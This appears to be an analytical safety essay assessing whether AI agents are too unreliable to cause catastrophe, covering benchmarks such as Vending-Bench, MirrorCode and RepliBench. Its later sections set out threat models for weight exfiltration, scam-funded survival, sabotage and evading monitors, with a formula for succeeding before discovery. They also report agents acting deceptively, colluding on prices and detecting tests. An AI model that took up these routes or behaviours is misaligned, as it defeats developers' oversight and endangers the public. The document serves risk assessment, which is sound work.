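The clearest example comes from METR's research on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from public software projects. An agent passes if its change to the code makes the project's tests succeed. In a March 2026 note, METR reported that many of the changes that pass would not be merged into the project's main code. Maintainers also care whether others can understand the new code and whether it will cause trouble later, and tests written for one particular bug can't cover all of this. A score on such a benchmark therefore counts some work as finished that a professional would send back.

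Epoch AI has twice tested AI models on its own work. In one test, *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher had models try several of the researcher's own tasks and asked whether the results were good enough to use. One task was to analyse some data and write an article about it. Claude Opus 4.5 produced a post that looked acceptable on the surface but was "off" in many ways, including style and facts. Even after Epoch's staff had given the model two rounds of comments, the researcher would rather have rewritten the post from scratch. Another task was to copy a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. ChatGPT Atlas, an agent that operates a web browser, did part of this but had serious trouble with the footnotes.

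The researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would be able to write such an article by the end of 2026, and a 50% chance only by around late 2028 or early 2029. The researcher gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to move the article to the websites by the end of 2026.

Epoch repeated the exercise on a larger scale in the autumn of 2026, testing six models on real tasks from its own work (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the two highest scores on Epoch's capabilities index. This is limited evidence of incapacity, because a model can miss that standard narrowly or by a wide margin, and work that Epoch wouldn't accept from an employee might be good enough for many other purposes.

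Still, the models' advertised results are strikingly different. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 18 November and, in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, described it as setting "a new quality bar for AI in complex professional work". On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, the company's previous flagship. It gained 6.2 points on an internal OpenAI benchmark of long projects in fields such as consulting and finance, and more than doubled Fable 5.2's pass rate on a set of legal assignments.

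One possible reason is that models have become good at getting high grades. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi argues that GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. He also thinks it is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not match the user's intention. This is one commentator's impression, and he says some users like the model. If he is right, benchmarks graded by an AI will overstate such a model's ability, as Epoch's result suggests.

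The Remote Labor Index measures paid work more broadly. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, launched it in October 2025. They gave agents whole freelance projects in areas such as product design, game development and data analysis, and a panel of 40 judges decided whether a reasonable client would accept the results. *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* (Jones, 2025) reports that the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of its projects, and Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 0.8%.

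By July 2026 the best score had risen more than sixfold. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 scored 16.1%, according to results relayed by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in his newsletter (Clark, *Import AI 464*, 2026). The projects also cover architecture, animation, video and audio, so many failures probably reflect poor visual and audio skills, which matter little for most routes to a catastrophe. The low scores are good evidence that agents can't yet replace freelancers, but much weaker evidence about whether they could run a hacking operation.

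Open-ended research is closer to what AI R&D automation would require. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test in which a Princeton-led team asked agents to answer the main questions of two unpublished AI papers. The papers' original authors reviewed the results and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them on the basis of poor or artificial data. The agents' own AI reviews had raised many of the same objections as the human reviewers, and the agents responded mainly by adding caveats to their existing findings.

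This is early evidence, because there were only two papers and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them and may have favoured their own approach. It agrees with the weak results that Kinniment and colleagues obtained on METR's judgement tasks. The agents in the Princeton study had information about what was wrong but failed to change course.

### Which harmful tasks resemble tests?

For an inability argument, it matters whether the agent could tell that a step in a harmful plan had failed. An agent trying to break into a computer can tell whether it has gained access. If it copies a model to another machine, it can check whether the model runs there, and if it tries to make a program faster, it can time it. For steps like these, test results are a better guide than the disappointing record in real work, which may understate the danger.

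Much of what disappoints an employer would not matter to an attacker, whose code doesn't have to be readable and may need to work only once. Epoch's objections to style would be irrelevant too. An agent pursuing its own plan would also avoid a common cause of failure at work, misunderstanding what another person wants.

Other steps give little or no feedback. An agent that tries to stay hidden may not learn that an action looked suspicious until someone starts investigating. An agent also can't easily check its work along the way when it is winning a person's trust over several weeks, choosing when to act, or deciding which research direction should get scarce computing time. For these steps, the results from Epoch and Princeton are more informative than a software horizon. Earning money falls in between, since the agent can see its balance, but the result may come late and depends on how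 other people behave.

Feedback matters because it lets an agent discard failed attempts and try again. Suppose a plan has five tasks, each with the 46% success rate that OpenAI found for tasks of two to four hours. If the agent can't tell whether a task has succeeded and carries on regardless, the chance that all five succeed is only 2%. If it can recognise each failure and make up to three independent attempts at each task, the chance is 42%. Real attempts are rarely independent, as METR's repeated runs show, so the improvement would be smaller in practice. But a success rate that looks too low for a long plan may be high enough when every part can be checked and failures have minor consequences.

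The company data make agents look more capable than they would be on their own, because researchers choose the tasks, describe them and decide what to do with the results. Whatever its plan, a rogue agent would have to divide up the whole project itself, and a bad division could waste all the work that followed. OpenAI's 46% is the success rate for tasks that a person has already shaped, so it is weak evidence of how well an agent would divide up a project.

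The gap between tests and real work offers less protection against AI R&D automation than against a rogue agent, because people can supply the judgement that the AI lacks. Anthropic's doubled rate of progress may be an example, although METR's estimate is uncertain (thezvi gives the interval as roughly 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI-assisted research, but Naam points to an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

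## What happens when agents are left to run for days?

"Multi-day" work can mean that an agent runs for days or that the task would take a person days, and these times can differ widely. In tests published in June 2026, one agent needed 14 hours for a programming task that would probably take a person weeks. Another ran for 19 days on one task and apparently still did not get it right. METR's time horizons measure only how long the task would take a person. But the inability argument also depends on whether an agent can keep working, because a rogue agent would have to pursue one goal for weeks while its situation changed.

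### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI testing company Andon Labs, studied this in *Vending-Bench* (2025) with a long job made up of easy steps. In their simulation, an agent runs a vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It has to find suppliers, order goods by email, restock the machine and set prices. Another language model writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula determines how much customers buy at a given price. The score is the agent's final net worth, including cash and the value of unsold stock.

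A run lasts up to 2,000 messages and ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs take 5 to 10 hours of real time, and the most economical model got through 222 simulated days in that time. Each model did five runs. For comparison, one person with no knowledge of the simulation did the same job for five hours.

| | Average net worth | Worst run | Share of the run before sales stopped |
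|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 80% |
| One person, one run | $844 | $844 | 100% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 50% |

The two best models beat the person on average, partly because the person got through only 67 simulated days. But each also had a run in which it sold nothing. In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tracked the average sales of every product and worked out that it sold more at weekends, which the person never noticed. Claude gave up after about 18 simulated days in its shortest run.

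The breakdowns usually began with the same small mistake. The agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and assumed that the goods had arrived by that morning, when they might come later in the day. Its attempt to restock then failed. The agents treated this error as a crisis, where a person would have waited or checked again. In the 18-day run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet looked for a support team that did not exist and declared the business closed. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, it wrote to the FBI to report a financial crime. In another run, o3-mini began describing its actions instead of using its tools, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action every day, at first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's.

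These runs look like the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured. Once an agent's recent history consists of messages about a failing business, it is likely to produce another. A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for example, stopped working for hundreds of messages, then read the date on a delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

Backlund and Petersson also tested whether the agents failed because their context window, the text a model can take into account at once, was full. They had capped it at 30,000 tokens, after which the oldest text dropped out, although agents could store notes. Across nine models, the average day on which sales stopped correlated only weakly (0.167) with the average day on which the context window filled up, so they concluded that longer input could not fully explain the failures.

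That correlation is fragile, since it rises to about 0.8 when one model, Gemini 2.0 Pro, is excluded. Even a correlation of 0.8 would not show that full memory causes failure, because a model that takes fewer actions per day would fill its memory later and also get through more days. Other results support the conclusion better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and GPT-4o mini did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with 10,000. So a larger memory alone would probably not have prevented the breakdowns.

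### Newer models in the same business

Andon Labs has since made the test harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version lasts a simulated year and adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is now the agent's bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. Claude Opus 4.6 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on this test when Anthropic released it in February 2026, and Futurism described it as a major improvement.

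The most recent scores come from a variant in which several agents compete, each with its own vending machine. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), Claude Opus 5 finished the year with the highest average balance, $11,182. The agents could email one another and began coordinating prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it.

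Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 a year when no other agents are competing. Opus 5's average of $11,182 over a year is 18% of that, though competition probably lowered it and the $63,000 is theoretical. Still, the result means that agents now stay in business much longer than the models of early 2025 did. Today's agents seem to fall short mainly in how well they trade.

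A final balance can't confirm this, because it could reflect bad prices, bad suppliers or a few disastrous weeks. *AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark in which agents run vending machines at several sites, makes the same objection to judging agents by final results alone, so it also examines their performance at individual sites and how it changes over time.

### A real shop

In June 2025, Anthropic described the first phase of *Project Vend*, in which an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office with help from Andon Labs. Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods that employees requested, but it made too many mistakes to run the shop successfully, and Anthropic wrote that it "would not hire Claudius". The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* recounts that Claudius lost money, went through an identity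 crisis, and let employees talk it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value.

Anthropic thought most of these failures could be fixed, some by changing the agent's setup and others by using better models. It did both in the second phase, giving Claudius newer models and more tools, including software for tracking customers. Claudius also expanded to New York, London and a second machine in San Francisco. Anthropic reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared as this phase went on.

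The staff changed the system throughout, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the models, or whether an agent could have run the business without that help. According to The Decoder, people could still manipulate the agent, and it still ran into legal problems.

A similar kiosk in a newspaper's offices did much worse. Futurism reports that one agent ran the kiosk, another acted as its chief executive, and they started with $1,000. The agents bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and soon went broke. Putting a second agent in charge was evidently not enough to prevent bad decisions.

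Customers in Vending-Bench respond to prices and variety according to a formula, but the customers in these offices could argue with the agent and try to trick it. Doing well in the simulation is therefore weak evidence that an agent could earn money from people who want to take advantage of it, as METR expects a rogue replicating agent would have to.

### Consistency from one run to the next

The gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's best and worst runs would not show up in an average. Researchers had already proposed a measure of this kind of inconsistency in 2024. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, had agents serve simulated customers while following a company's rules, and compared the final state of the company's database with the correct one. They repeated each task and calculated pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. If *p*ₜ is the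 chance of success at task *t* and there are *T* tasks, then

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t^{\,k}$$

An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a pass^8, the chance of succeeding at a task in all eight attempts, of 0.4%. An agent that always succeeds at half of the tasks and always fails at the rest has the same average success rate, but its pass^8 is 50%. GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 on the retail tasks was below 25%.

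A low pass^k would be a serious weakness for an agent that must do something delicate many times without a mistake, but a much smaller one for an agent that can try again.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, extended this idea with 12 measures, based on how engineers assess aircraft and nuclear reactors. The team, at Princeton University, grouped the measures into four dimensions:

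- Consistency: does the agent get the same result, in a similar way and at a similar cost, when it repeats a task?
- Robustness: does it still succeed when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone words the request differently?
- Predictability: does its stated confidence match how often it is right?
- Safety: how often does it break rules, and how much harm follows?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released over about two years, on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose considerably over that period, but reliability improved only slightly, and models from all the leading companies had similar scores. The researchers think consistency and predictability most need further work. They left safety out of the overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would still have a good average.

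This is evidence that more capable agents are not automatically more dependable, but it is weaker evidence that they are incapable, because the measures are designed to be independent of how often an agent succeeds. For a task with success rate *p*, the consistency of outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 whether the agent always succeeds or always fails. A model that improves from never completing a task to completing it half the time therefore drops from 1 to 0. Agents also score lower for taking a different route each time, which is a problem for a company that has to audit them but might help an agent trying to avoid detection.

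In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) asked whether very capable models would fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by taking nonsensical actions that serve no goal. They divided a model's errors into bias, the mistakes it repeats every time it attempts a task, and variance, the mistakes that differ from one attempt to the next. They defined incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

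Hägele and colleagues found that failures became more incoherent the longer a model reasoned and acted, for every task and leading model they measured. Larger models were more coherent in some experiments and less coherent in others, so they concluded that scale alone is unlikely to remove the incoherence.

For the inability argument, this suggests that a long run that goes wrong is more likely to end in confusion than in a sustained pursuit of something harmful. But incoherence is the share of a model's errors that is random, so it does not measure how often the model fails. If a model failed only once in a thousand attempts and every failure was random, it would be completely incoherent by this measure and still very capable. The Vending-Bench breakdowns had elements of both systematic and random error. Agents repeatedly misread the delivery date in the same way, but what they did next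 varied between runs.

### Moving Bun to another language

Some long projects succeeded in 2026. The best known is the conversion of Bun, a widely used tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes converting it in 11 days with about 50 workflows, which are scripts that coordinate many agents. He discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the rewrite.

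According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, Sumner forbade the agents to use slow commands, including Rust's standard build tool. The work was still too slow, so he divided it among four groups of 16 Claude agents and gave each group its own copy of the code. They converted all 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days. Each change went through two further reviews for faults before the agents committed it.

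The result did not compile. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing roughly 1,600 compiler errors, one part of the program at a time. There was about one error for every 335 lines of the original. The agents could repair the errors because the compiler identified them. If each error had been fatal, as the simple theory of compounding assumes, the project could not have succeeded.

There is some independent evidence that the new version works. Sumner says that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has used it since 17 June and that hardly anyone noticed. The developer Simon Willison (2026) found that the copy of Claude Code on his own computer contained a version of Bun newer than any official release, which supports Sumner's claim that Claude Code uses the new version.

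The agents did a huge amount of work in total, but little of it was long work by a single agent. Sixty-four copies converted an average of about 8,400 lines each, and much of this could happen in parallel. Under METR's rule about divisible work, the conversion stage is therefore more like many shorter tasks than one enormous one. Fitting the parts together afterwards was harder to divide, but it was done with the compiler's output as a guide.

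Sumner also chose the goal, made trial runs, divided up the work and changed the method when it was too slow. One engineer for 11 days is very little supervision for half a million lines of code, but it came at the points where a bad decision would have affected everything else. The project therefore shows what agents can do with an expert in charge. Willison (2026) called it "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering" and credits techniques such as the trial runs and hostile reviews.

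### Rebuilding programs without help

In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that Epoch AI developed with METR, an unsupervised agent has to rebuild a complete program without seeing its code. It can run the original program, read its documentation and study examples of its input. The 25 target programs range from simple utilities to interpreters for programming languages.

The new program must produce exactly the same output as the original on hundreds or thousands of tests. According to Epoch AI, the agent can check its work against most of these tests at any time, but an average of 34% are hidden. An agent that only stored the answers to the visible tests would therefore fail. The agent has no internet access, and when Epoch told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

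The most striking result is for gotree, a set of tools for biologists with about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands. Epoch and METR believe that a software engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14 hours for $251. Its best versions failed one of 2,001 tests, so it did not strictly solve the task, but Epoch considers the result nearly perfect.

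One such success is roughly consistent with METR's measurements. Extending METR's curve for the previous version, Claude Opus 4.6, gives a success rate of 24% for tasks that take a person two weeks and 8% for tasks that take 17 weeks. But Opus 4.7 did well across the benchmark. The top score at the June launch was 56%, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 achieved this score and that GPT-5.5 scored 44%. The developers estimate that the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and managed only simpler programs, such as a calendar tool (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 466*).

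At the launch, no model had completely solved any of the large tasks. An agent worked on one of the largest for 19 days without human help, at a cost of $2,600, and presumably did not completely solve it either. The run still shows that an agent can work for weeks without a person to restart it, but not that the agent used the time well.

The models may also have seen some of the original programs in training, since all are public except a few that Epoch keeps private. Epoch found that agents rebuilt several programs that showed no signs of memorisation and failed on others that did. Memorisation therefore does not seem to explain most of the results, but Epoch can't rule out that it helped.

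### Which failures remain

In early 2025, agents often met a minor problem and never got back to work, but this no longer seems to limit the best models. Agents now work on programs for days, and the real shops rarely had a losing week once the second phase was under way. However, people are more likely to publish successes like the Bun port than failed attempts, and no study has measured how often today's agents break down in long runs. The Princeton study also gives some reason to think that they still break down occasionally.

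Part of the improvement must come from the models. In MirrorCode, the estimated rise from 30% to 56% in a year compares models on the same tests. The scaffold is also simple. It lets an agent run commands, edit files and test its program, and it condenses earlier text when the context window is full. Agents can therefore do work that would take a person weeks without an elaborate scaffold like Sumner's, at least on medium-sized programs. They may need a large token budget, since Epoch now allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt, about 400 times as many as a typical run of the original Vending-Bench.

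The successful programming projects also had very precise goals. Both already had a working program to copy, and a compiler or set of tests could identify particular mistakes. An agent running a shop can't work out from low sales whether the price is wrong, the product is wrong or the machine is empty, and a customer who has talked it into a bad deal won't tell it that the deal is bad.

The persistent failures are in this second kind of work. Agents in business still earn far less than a good strategy would, break agreements, and let people manipulate them. Better tools helped Claudius, but Anthropic's staff had to notice what was going wrong and build those tools. An agent operating without its developer's knowledge would have to notice its own failures and build its own tools.

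## How much autonomy would a catastrophe require?

The first premise of the inability argument is that certain catastrophes would require long, coherent work by an AI system. METR relied on this premise in 2025 when it judged a 20-hour horizon too low for two threat models, but it did not say what horizon would be high enough. A time horizon describes one agent making one attempt at one task without help, and some routes to a catastrophe resemble that situation much more than others.

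The table divides three threat models into their main tasks. Nobody has timed people on most of this work, so the task lengths are rough estimates.

| Threat model | Task | Likely length for a skilled person | What one failure does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | Write and repair research code | Hours to weeks | Little, because tests reveal most mistakes |
| | Run an experiment | Hours to days | Wastes computing time |
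| | Choose what to research | Months before the result is clear | Slows progress |
| Survival outside the developer's control | Copy the model out of the developer's systems | Days or weeks if security is good | May end the attempt |
| | Get money | Days for each scheme | Little, while other schemes remain |
| | Rent computers and install copies | Hours | Little, while other providers remain |
| | Avoid investigators | Months or years | Loses some copies, or all of them if one leads to the rest |
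| Sabotage within a developer | Plant a flaw in code, data or research results | Minutes to days | Little if it looks like an honest mistake; otherwise it may end the attempt |
| | Keep the flaw hidden | Often no further work | May end the attempt |

Most of these tasks are short enough that current models could succeed at them at least sometimes. The long ones are choosing research directions and avoiding investigators. Both depend on judgement, where METR found models weakest.

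### Automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, the group that wrote *AI 2027*, has estimated how much autonomy this threat model requires. One milestone in its forecasts is the "automated coder", an AI system that could replace an AI company's entire coding staff. The group assumes that such a system would need a time horizon of one year, a requirement it reduced from three years in 2026. A year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, which is 125 times the 16 hours that METR gave as a minimum for Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon and 500 times the model's four-hour 80% horizon.

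A gap of that size would remain even with all the measurement errors discussed earlier. But the requirement is based on a judgement about how much a programmer's work depends on holding a large project together, not on an experiment. It was cut by a factor of three within a year, which suggests that the evidence does not constrain it much. Even an automated coder would leave part of the job to people. The main limiting factor discussed in thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* is "research taste", the ability to come up with ideas worth pursuing.

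The requirement is also that AI replace people, but research could speed up a great deal before that happens. METR (2026) made this point in May, when it reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report. METR did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion, partly because the argument overlooked this possible acceleration. It also objected to Anthropic's reliance on a staff survey, which had too few respondents and questions too coarse to reveal much about the level of risk. Anthropic's next report, in August, kept this risk at "low". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was noticeably less confident this time, because its best task-based tests had become too easy to distinguish between models.

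Autonomy might also not be enough to cause a catastrophe. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines two obstacles that would remain even if AI systems did all the research. A company has a fixed amount of computing power, which limits how many experiments it can run at once, and training each new model may take months. Forethought thinks these obstacles would slow progress but might not stop it from accelerating, because better algorithms have repeatedly reduced the computing power that experiments and training runs need. Time horizons could therefore be a poor guide to this threat, since research may accelerate dangerously while they are still short, or fail to do so even when they are very long.

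### Survival outside the developer's control

METR studied rogue replication in 2024, before it had published any time horizons. According to PulseAugur's summary of the analysis, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, agents could earn significant revenue by entering existing scam markets and get substantial computing power through illegitimate channels. METR thought authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down groups of such agents operating in secret. It still gave low priority to a separate test threshold for replication and concentrated on general autonomy and adaptability, which it considered more important.

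The 2024 analysis found few external barriers that would stop a capable agent, and the November 2025 verdict was that the agents of the time were not capable enough. Together, these findings mean that the protection comes almost entirely from the agents' shortcomings.

The UK AI Security Institute has measured those shortcomings. Its benchmark *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues, 2025) has 86 tasks in 20 families, covering four parts of replication: getting resources, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of a computer system, installing the model on new computers, and keeping it running there. The five models tested could rent cloud computers, write programs that spread themselves, and copy weights out of weakly protected systems. They had trouble passing the identity checks that financial and cloud companies use, and setting up lasting deployments.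 *RepliBench* concludes that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

RepliBench reports its results as pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, whereas τ-bench's pass^k measure requires every attempt to succeed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model tested, had a pass@10 above 50% in 15 of the 20 task families, and in 9 of the 20 on their hardest versions. If the ten attempts were independent, a success rate of about 6.7% per attempt would be enough for a pass@10 of 50%.

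The same model had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. A model with a one-hour horizon could therefore complete some tasks in most of the areas that replication requires, if given several attempts. Later models did much better. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the institute reported success rates of about 5% in 2023 and 60% in 2025 on its replication tests, though it still thought a replication attempt was unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

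RepliBench tests the parts of self-replication separately, and an agent would have to put them together. Surviving indefinitely may not require a long task horizon, because a project can last for years without being a long task in METR's sense. Renewing a server's rental, replacing a lost copy and sending another batch of fraudulent emails are short jobs that an agent would repeat, and it could keep most of what it needed between jobs in written notes. The Conficker worm began spreading in 2008 and was still on many computers years later, although it could not plan. A large AI model is much harder to hide than a worm, because it needs expensive processors that somebody has to pay for.

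Responding to people who are looking for the agent is the part of the work that requires coherence. Investigators learn from each failure, so a method that worked last month may expose the agent this month. RepliBench does not include such investigators.

Survival would not be a catastrophe in itself. A few copies of a current model on rented computers would have far less computing power than any AI company, and would probably fall further behind as the companies released better models. The copies would have to expand before they could do catastrophic damage, and a larger operation makes more payments and leaves more traces. Surviving may require abilities close to those of current models, but becoming dangerous probably requires much greater ones.

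### Sabotage from within a developer

Sabotage needs the least autonomy, because the agent can do it within a project the developer has already set up. An agent helping to build a company's next model already has computers, a goal and people who restart it when it gets stuck. It could cause harm just by doing some of its assigned work badly, for example by leaving a security hole or distorting the results of a safety test.

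Anthropic's definition of sabotage risk shows how small such an action could be. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), it covers autonomous actions "that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The agent doesn't have to carry out the catastrophe, or even still be in use when it happens. In its report, Anthropic judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 to be very low but not negligible. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its rating for a closely related category, misalignment in high-stakes settings, from "very low" to "low" in August 2026.

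METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assessed whether agents could start and maintain a rogue deployment, which does not settle how much autonomy a catastrophe would require. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* notes that METR explicitly excluded indirect undermining of human control, meaning behaviour that could prepare a later takeover without directly seizing power. An agent that couldn't sustain a rogue deployment for a week might still be able to do this.

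Sabotage is therefore limited mostly by what the agents are inclined to do and whether anyone would catch them. METR (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them. But outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. METR also thought that people could probably monitor the most advanced models by reading their reasoning, because the models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. The companies' actual monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but they varied in quality, and an agent could disable or fool some of them.

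Some evidence suggests that models lack the necessary stealth. According to METR's *Notes*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all struggled to evade monitors in August 2025. People do better at this. METR's *Updates* describe two exercises in 2026 in which testers spent three weeks attacking the internal monitoring systems of Anthropic and then of OpenAI, and found new vulnerabilities in both. Models are also gaining at least one skill useful for sabotage. In November 2026, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of capability, and METR reports that recent models are increasingly able to tell them apart, often because the test environment looks fake.

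An argument that a model is incapable of sabotage would therefore have to show that the model can't hide a harmful action within its ordinary work, and a 50% time horizon is almost no evidence about whether it can.

### Trying more than once

A low success rate may not be reassuring if an agent can make many attempts. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%.

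This assumes that failures cost nothing. Suppose instead that people notice each failure with probability *q*, and that the first failure they notice ends the whole attempt. If *p* is the chance of success per try, an agent that can keep trying indefinitely succeeds before it is discovered with probability

$$P = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,q}$$

With *p* at 5% and *q* at 20%, each try has a 5% chance of success, a 19% chance of discovery and a 76% chance of changing nothing. The agent therefore succeeds before it is discovered about 21% of the time (5 in 24). The table gives results for other values of *p* and *q*.

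| Chance that people notice a failure | Success before discovery at 5% per try | Success before discovery at 20% per try |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | 96% |
| 5% | 51% | 83% |
| 20% | 21% | 56% |
| 50% | 10% | 33% |

If an agent succeeds 5% of the time, people have to notice about one in 19 of its failures for discovery to be as likely as success. If it succeeds 20% of the time, they have to notice one in four. The risk therefore rises as the agent improves, unless monitoring improves enough to match.

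Companies publish little that would help estimate *q*. Anthropic has come closest, with figures reported in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company analysed more than a billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made in August 2026. A monitor that checks actions before they happen blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 that month. A second system flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand for further review, and human reviewers received about 50 high-priority cases a week. These figures measure how often the monitors react, but not how many harmful actions they miss. A blocked action also counts as a discovery in the formula only if someone investigates and stops the agent.

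METR's repeated runs showed that the other assumption, that attempts are independent, is usually false. An average success rate of 5% could mean that the model always succeeds at one task in 20 and never at the other 19. A hundred attempts at any one task would then be no more likely to succeed than a single attempt.

But an agent may be free to choose its task. If the model can get past the defences of one company in 20, an agent that tries 100 companies will almost certainly find one it can break into, even though repeated attacks on any of the others would fail. Repetition is therefore most dangerous where there are many possible targets, as in fraud or breaking into poorly protected computers. It helps much less against a single well-defended target, such as the system where a developer stores its model weights. A developer also has more reason than a fraud victim to investigate a failed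 attempt.

### Dividing the work

Time horizons measure one agent, but a company can run thousands. Business Today reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If a project can be split into parts that each fit within one agent's horizon, many agents together may finish it even if none could do so alone.

How far this lowers the requirement depends on the task. A thousand agents could run a thousand separate scams without communicating. They could write different parts of a program if someone had specified how the parts should fit together, as happened in the Bun port. Choosing a research direction is harder to split, because the value of one choice depends on the others. METR's definition of a long task already excludes work that divides easily. The first premise should therefore be only that some catastrophes require work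 that is both long and indivisible.

However, somebody has to divide the work, as Sumner did for Bun. No one has shown that a group of agents can plan and divide a months-long project without such a person, though agents organised themselves without permission in at least one incident in 2026.

Having many agents is also a disadvantage when they need to stay hidden. If each of 1,000 agents has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the group away, the group has a 63% chance of being exposed. A developer's own agents can be numerous without attracting attention, because the developer started them. Dividing the work among many agents therefore lowers the autonomy needed for AI research more than it does for rogue replication.

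### When people supply the coherence

An agent that loses track of a long project can still contribute to it if a person keeps track. For AI research, this is the strongest reason to doubt the first premise. By METR's 2025 reasoning, if research is to go ten times faster, people can spend at most a tenth of the original working time supervising agents. For a twofold speed-up, they could spend up to half of the original time, so an agent that needs frequent correction might be good enough.

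METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the main test of whether something like this is happening. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to extracts quoted by thezvi, it received internal benchmark scores, data on training and computing power, records of the code staff wrote, and internal surveys of how much AI was helping, and it held about 15 interviews with key staff.

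In the central measurement, METR found that the scores of Anthropic's best models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes new, unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October.

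METR estimates a doubling overall, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, based partly on non-public evidence. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks and uses March 2024 to October 2025 as the baseline.

METR then asked what had caused the change. It is confident that training compute was not growing faster than before. According to Rodriguez in *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, the other possible causes (a wave of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough) might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted. METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though Infobae notes that METR considers this number very uncertain.

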